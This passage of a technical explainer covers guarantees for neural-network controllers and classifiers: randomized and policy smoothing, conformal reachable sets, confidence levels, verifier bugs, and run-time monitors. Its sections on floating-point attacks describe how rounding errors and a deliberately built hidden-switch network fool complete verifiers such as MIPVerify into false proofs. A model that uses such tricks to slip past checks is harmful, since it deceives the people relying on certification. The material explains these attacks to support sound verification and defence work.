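Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The change moves the centre of the noise but not its shape. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the function that loses the most from such a move. It gives the answer everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original centre, and the adversary pushes the centre B/σ standard deviations towards that boundary.

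The answer remains the most common one as long as the probability stays above one half, which holds for every change shorter than the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, this is about three of 255 brightness levels per value. A radius of this size covers slight pixel noise but not the image changes caused by different weather.

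### An adversary that adapts

A controller receives a sequence of noisy readings, and the adversary can observe what happens before choosing the next change. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows that the argument above then fails. Suppose a run has two readings, and the adversary increases the second if the noise in the first was positive and decreases it otherwise. Over many runs, the pairs of readings form two half-clouds that have moved in opposite directions, rather than one round cloud with a shifted centre, so the comparison of two identical shapes no longer applies.

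The repair by Kumar and colleagues has two parts. First, they prove that an adversary who makes random choices is no more dangerous than one who follows a fixed rule, because some fixed set of choices does at least as much damage as the average. Then they prove that no fixed rule can lower the guaranteed probability more than spending the whole budget B on one coordinate of the first reading. That strategy only shifts the cloud, so the original formula holds again. The adversary can use what it learns to time its attack, but this does not worsen the worst case. The researchers also construct a game in which an adversary achieves the bound exactly, so no better formula is possible without further assumptions about the game.

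In this formula, p is the probability that a whole run succeeds, and B limits the combined size of all the changes in the run:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ B,

where εₜ is the change to the reading at step t. If a controller succeeds in 99% of its noisy runs, it still succeeds in at least 91% when B = σ and in at least 63% when B = 2σ. The individual commands may change under attack, whereas earlier methods required every command to stay the same and gave no useful guarantee if a single one changed.

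The method, called policy smoothing, adds fresh noise once per step, so the controller does not take longer to run. But a single noisy reading can land on a spike. With a noise level of 0.1 and the state at 0.05, the spike controller would violate its limit at about 4% of steps. The guarantee therefore gives a probability of success or an average total reward.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two small control problems and two Atari games, using 10,000 simulated runs for each guarantee. For a cart-pole and a one-point version of Pong, the reward guaranteed under any attack within the budget was higher than the reward an ordinary controller earned under one practical attack. Their attack on the smoothed controllers did much less damage than the guarantee allows, but they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

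The guarantees also weaken as runs get longer, and they did not extend well to full games of Pong. An adversary that spreads its budget B evenly over 100 steps can change each reading by only a tenth of B, so a budget that covers a constant sensor error must grow with the length of the run. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes bounds on the total reward directly with convex optimisation, whereas the method of Kumar and colleagues had to bound the probability of exceeding each of many reward levels.

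### Conformal reachable sets

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses simulated runs to build a reachable set that contains a new run with a stated probability. The engineer first predicts a typical trajectory, for example with a simple model of the loop. The score of each of n random runs is its largest distance from the prediction at any time. For a coverage of 1 − a, the radius of the reachable set is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest score.

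With 999 runs and a coverage of 99.9%, the rank is 999, so the radius is the largest score. If a new run comes from the same source as the others, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the largest score, so the new run leaves the set with a probability of at most one in 1,000. This reasoning does not depend on any property of the network or the plant, so it applies to any controller that engineers can simulate. NNV offers a statistical method of this kind for very large networks.

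A conformal set can exclude rare failures and still meet its coverage guarantee. If the spike controller starts from a random state in [−1, 1], a conformal set with 99% coverage for the next state is roughly [−0.5, 0.5]. The next state can reach 2.025, but fewer than 1% of starting states lead outside this interval. The guarantee holds for random starts but gives no protection against an adversary who chooses x = 0.05.

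### What "99.9% confidence" covers

If 6,905 random runs of a system all succeed, an engineer can state with 99.9% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. A system that fails more often than this, or exactly this often, would pass the test with a probability of at most 0.999^6,905, or about 0.1%. An engineer who uses the test on many systems would therefore wrongly approve at most one in 1,000 of those that fail too often. The 99.9% is not the probability that a particular system is safe.

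The 999 runs in the conformal example also give a figure of 99.9%, but here it is the probability that one new run stays inside the set, averaged over all the sets the procedure might have produced. The confidence that the particular set obtained covers at least 99.9% of future runs is only 63%.

In policy smoothing, the confidence level applies only to the estimate of how the controller performs without an attack. Kumar and colleagues used 95% confidence, and with 10,000 runs their estimate of each probability is accurate to within 1.4 percentage points. Raising the confidence to 99.9% widens this margin to only 1.9 points. If the estimate is within its margin, the bound holds against every adversary within the budget.

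A confidence level applies only to the conditions tested, which may differ from real conditions. If engineers simulate only dry roads, 99.9% confidence does not extend to wet roads, and more runs will not change that.

### The routes compared

| Route | What it establishes | For which inputs | Cost in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier | No violation from the proven cells | Every image the generator can draw | 1,043 GPU-hours for two state variables |
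| Attack on scene parameters | A concrete failure, or nothing | The scenes tried in the simulator | One simulated run per scene |
| Policy smoothing | A minimum success rate or average reward, with a stated confidence | Every change to the readings within a total budget, on top of randomly drawn runs | 10,000 simulated runs per controller |
| Conformal reachable set | A set that a new run leaves with at most a stated probability | Runs from the same source as the test, without an adversary | 999 simulated runs for 99.9% |

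For a model with billions of parameters, only methods that need nothing but simulated runs are practical today, and even these can be slow. If a model takes 0.2 seconds per decision, 10,000 runs of 250 steps take about 139 hours on one processor. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one run in a million takes about 6.9 million runs without a failure, or about 11 years on the same processor.

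## How a verified controller can still fail

A verified controller can still fail because the proof is about a mathematical model, in which the network computes with real numbers and the plant follows its equations exactly. The real controller runs on a chip that rounds numbers, and the equations only approximate the machine it drives. The verifier can also contain bugs, and its user can specify the wrong property to prove.

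### Rounding errors that break a proof

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, so most additions and multiplications in a network introduce a small rounding error. In single precision, the usual format for networks, the error in one operation is at most about six parts in 100 million. A layer adds up many products, and the total depends on the order of the additions, which differs between processors and software libraries.

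Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these errors into an attack. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, and checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They then searched for images that the running network misclassifies inside a box for which MIPVerify reports a proof. The search has three steps:

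1. Darken a correctly classified image until lowering its brightness by another factor of 10⁻⁷ would change the verdict from "proved" to "violated". The smallest margin in the box around this image is positive but tiny.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the box where the margin is smallest.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, and keep the changes that lower the margin computed by the real program.

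The third step works because the output does not vary smoothly at this scale. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to 10⁻⁶, the output fluctuated irregularly, even though no ReLU switched on or off.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same network, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, the attack found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. A GPU method that gives up some numerical accuracy for speed accounted for 32 of the 82, but all five implementations failed at least eight times.

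Loose bounds give some accidental protection. The CROWN algorithm verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, whose margins were too small to prove with such loose bounds.

Many controller specifications have enough margin to tolerate rounding errors. In the one-dimensional loop, |x'| ≤ 1 holds with a margin of 0.5, so an error of 10⁻⁷ cannot violate it. The Lyapunov condition is easier to violate near the target, because V(x) and V(x') both approach zero there and the margin shrinks to zero with them. If rounding changes the command by up to η at every step, the proof shows only that the state ends up within η of the target, as with a persistent sensor error. A verifier can therefore treat rounding like any other error in the control input, if its size has a proven bound.

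### A network designed to fool its verifier

An attacker who supplies the network can exploit rounding without a near-tie. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built around a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The exact sum is 1, but neighbouring double-precision numbers of this size are at least 4 apart, so ω + 1 rounds to ω, and subtracting ω leaves 0. The result is 1 only if the computer adds the 1 last.

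The running network does add it last. MIPVerify hands the sum to an external solver, which may reorder it, and the neuron then appears to be off for every input. Zombori and colleagues tried three solvers, and all three made this mistake. A weight as large as 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network, so they also built a version that spreads it over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights. This version fooled all three solvers in more than 92% of cases.

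They then used the neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the switch turns on and the network outputs the next digit, so it classifies a 3 as a 4. An adversary who may change every pixel by 0.1 can trigger the switch on every image, so every image has a counterexample. MIPVerify reported counterexamples for 4.38% of images, the same as for the classifier without the switch.

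Their defence changes every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but ω and −ω no longer cancelled, and the remainder was far larger than 1. In about half of the cases the remainder is negative, which disables the switch. When it is positive, the switch still works, but MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the images. A certification body could cover both cases by approving the altered network instead of the original. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

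CROWN has a similar weakness. It merges layers whose ReLUs are always on, so it adds numbers in a different order from the running network. By choosing the weights themselves, Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN wrongly certified and that failed on all five implementations.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

Nobody has proved how much larger the verified box would have to be to make up for rounding errors. A sound method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval between them always contains the exact value. Its bounds must also cover the rounding errors of the deployed network, so the proof applies only to a particular way of computing the network. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

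PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues they limit this claim to CPUs, although PyRAT can also use a GPU for larger networks. The descriptions of the two highest-ranked tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, contain no such claim. The organisers acknowledge that their check of counterexamples uses finite precision, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on the software that runs the network.

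### Compressed networks on embedded chips

Small chips often store a network's weights and signals as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This changes the function that the network computes, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the one on the chip. Suppose the chip in the one-dimensional loop rounds the command to the nearest 0.1. For any state between −0.05 and 0.05 the command is then zero, so a state of 0.04 never changes. The loop still satisfies |x'| ≤ 1, but it no longer converges to the target.

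One remedy is to verify the compressed network itself. Rounding z to the nearest multiple of s always gives a value between z − s/2 and z + s/2, and these two lines can serve as linear bounds for the rounding step. The other remedy is to prove a limit on how much the two networks' commands differ, then verify the original network with a command error of that size. Here the limit is 0.05, which guarantees that the state ends up within 0.05 of the target, and this guarantee is exact.

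Compression can also remove the rounding problem. Integer additions give the same result in any order, so the verifier and the chip can compute identical numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the signals to multiples of one step size and the weights to multiples of another. If the product of the two step sizes is more than twice the largest possible numerical error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product eliminates the error. Networks whose weights are all 1 or −1 are the extreme case, and verifiers for them are both sound and complete. Compression to a shorter floating-point format does not have this advantage and can invalidate a guarantee computed for the longer format.

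### Bugs in the verifier

When a verifier wrongly reports a property as proved, the error is hard to notice without a known counterexample. *SoundnessBench* therefore plants counterexamples in networks. It trains each network to misclassify a chosen point in each of ten boxes by a small margin and to resist PGD everywhere else. It keeps only the planted points that AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps failed to find, which leaves 206 points in 26 small networks. The benchmark also contains boxes without a planted point, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

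The planted failures are narrow, like the spike in the one-dimensional controller. On two networks that the designers examined, changing each input by an average of at most 0.0003 and 0.0007 respectively restored the correct answer, although the boxes allowed changes of 0.5 and 0.2.

Any proof a tool reports for one of these 206 boxes is false. The table gives the totals for the versions the designers tested.

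| Tool | Boxes with a planted counterexample | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT could not handle the two transformers, which contain the other 20 boxes. PyRAT made no errors, but it found none of the planted counterexamples.

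All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from an error in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. Its code for average pooling assumed that the patches being averaged never overlap, so it returned wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's false proofs involved the transformers and a network with a smooth activation function. Marabou's developers suspect the fault lies in its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

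The usual way to check a verdict is to compare tools, but tools can agree and still be wrong. With the pooling bug, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same wrong verdict. Sharing a solver creates the same risk, and six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition require Gurobi or can use it.

Comparing verifiers' results also fails to catch an unsound proof when no tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for the whole transformer benchmark. No other tool could refute them, but they later turned out to be unsound. ACT's 2026 results on the same benchmark raise the same doubt. ACT checks its bounds against sampled outputs, which can reveal a bug but can miss a narrow failure. Some benchmark designers now leave false properties in on purpose. About 18% of the problems in one image benchmark have counterexamples, partly to expose false proofs.

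The competition's counts of wrong answers, including the one for SobolBox, have the same limit, because the organisers count a proof as false only if another tool supplies a counterexample.

SAT ReLU avoids this problem because its designer knows in advance which logic puzzles have solutions. The four tools with perfect results in 2026 therefore gave no false proofs on it. But a test of this kind finds bugs only in the code that it runs, and neither SAT ReLU nor the 2026 competition's version of SoundnessBench could have revealed the pooling bug. The networks in SAT ReLU have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, and the two networks in that version of SoundnessBench use only linear, convolutional and ReLU layers.

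### Proofs that a second program can check

A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to record its proof so that a simpler program can check it. Isac and colleagues developed a method for doing this in Marabou in 2022. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, and the method uses the weights as a certificate.

For example, suppose the verifier reports that the one-dimensional loop never reaches x' > 1 from a state with x ≥ 0. Both ReLUs are stable there, so x' = 0.5x, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

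0.5x > 1 and x ≤ 1.

Multiplying the second inequality by 0.5 and adding it to the first gives 0.5 > 1, which is impossible. The solver has to find the weight 0.5, but the checker needs only one multiplication and one addition. The checker can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors.

For a whole proof, the checker must also confirm that the pieces cover the entire box and that the inequalities describe the network correctly. Such a checker can be small enough to verify with a theorem prover, which is not realistic for a full verifier with GPU code and a commercial solver. The difficulty is the size of the proof, since a certificate for the quadrotor with lidar would have to account for all of the about 2.7 billion boxes that the verifier examined.

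Proof production also has to be built into each verifier, so proof checking cannot test the many verifiers that lack it, as *SoundnessBench* points out. Even a checked proof covers only the exact network and the property that the user wrote down.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

A wrongly written property caused the error in the certified controller for the vertical-takeoff aircraft. Wu and colleagues wanted to check every state in a box from −1 to 1 in each of six variables, except for a small cube around the target. A state lies outside the cube if the largest absolute value among its variables is at least 0.1. Yang and colleagues discovered that the code tested the smallest absolute value instead.

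A state passes the mistaken test only if all six values are at least 0.1 in absolute value. The checked region therefore covered 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the box, when it should have covered all but a millionth. It excluded every state in which any variable was close to zero, including every state in which the aircraft was nearly level. Almost every flight that settles at the target passes through such states.

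Yang and colleagues reproduced the published results with the faulty code, which Wu and colleagues corrected in December 2023.

An attack that samples the intended region can expose this kind of mistake, but only if someone writes the attack separately from the verifier's input. A verifier's built-in attack uses the same description of the region as the proof, so it would also have skipped the missing 47%.

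### When the machine differs from its equations

Simulation can't reveal an error in the plant's equations if it uses the same equations as the proof. Yang and colleagues confirmed in simulation that the Lyapunov function V falls along their quadrotor's paths, but they simulated the same model they had verified. Their proofs allow for uncertainty only in the initial state. For the quadrotor with lidar, the proof assumes exact distance readings and flat ground one metre below the target height. A crate on the ground would shorten some of the rays, and the proof does not cover the resulting readings.

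Some proofs use models even further from the physics to make verification easier. In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. A proof on that benchmark applies only to the network's approximation of the dynamics, and the proof by Dai and colleagues likewise applies only to their fitted quadrotor model.

A delay shows how badly a proof can fail when the model omits something. In the loop x' = x + 0.5π(x), the controller π(x) = −2x brings every state to the target in one step. Now suppose that the sensor reading is always one step old, except at the start. The loop becomes

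x_{t+1} = x_t − x_{t−1},

and a run that starts at 1 goes through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and repeats these values forever. With the slower controller π(x) = −x and the same delay, the run goes through 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.125 and dies out. The original proofs favour the faster controller and give no hint that it tolerates delay less well. To cover the delay, the designer can make the previous reading a second state variable, which doubles the number of variables in this example.

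Worn or weak motors are another common difference between the model and the real plant. In the plant x' = 1.5x + u, with commands limited to ±0.5 and the controller u = −x capped at those limits, the proof certified every state with |x| < 0.83. If the real motor delivers at most 0.4, a state that starts at 0.82 moves to 0.83, then to about 0.85, and keeps growing.

The designer can allow for this by giving the verifier the limit as an extra input that can take any value between 0.4 and 0.5. With the same required rate of decrease, the certified set then shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.67. Choosing the size of this disturbance margin takes measurements of the real machine, because a margin that is too small does not cover the machine's actual limit and one that is too large may leave nothing to certify.

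### Monitors that hand over to a backup

A run-time monitor checks the controller while it operates. The designer first proves that a simple backup controller keeps the state inside a safe set. At every step, the monitor uses the plant's equations to predict where the network's command would take the state. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on; otherwise it uses the backup's command. The state therefore stays in the set whatever the network does, so nobody has to verify the network.

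Suppose the spike controller has a monitor with [−1, 1] as the safe set and u = −x as the backup. At x = 0.05, the network's command of 3.95 would take the state to 2.025, outside the safe set, so the monitor sends −0.05 instead and the state moves to 0.025. The same method works for a network with billions of weights, as long as the monitor has access to the state. If the controller steers by camera, the monitor therefore needs another sensor or a proven limit on the error in the controller's estimate of the state.

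The monitor must also allow for sensor errors. If readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, the true next state may differ from the prediction by as much as 0.1, so the monitor must accept a command only if the predicted state lies between −0.9 and 0.9. The backup always passes this test, because the reading is at most 1.1 in size and the backup halves it.

The backup's proof also depends on the plant's equations, so a second monitor should compare each predicted state with the actual one. With the weakened motor, the state should fall from 0.82 to 0.73 but rises to 0.83. The monitor detects the fault at once from the 0.1 discrepancy, but by then no command within the motor's reduced strength can bring the state back. The monitor cannot detect the fault while |x| stays below 0.4, because the motor still delivers any command up to that size.

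The smaller certified set also solves this problem. If the system operates only where |x| ≤ 0.67, the weakened motor can still return the state to the target when the fault appears. At x = 0.6, for example, the monitor predicts 0.4 and measures 0.5, and the state can still recover.
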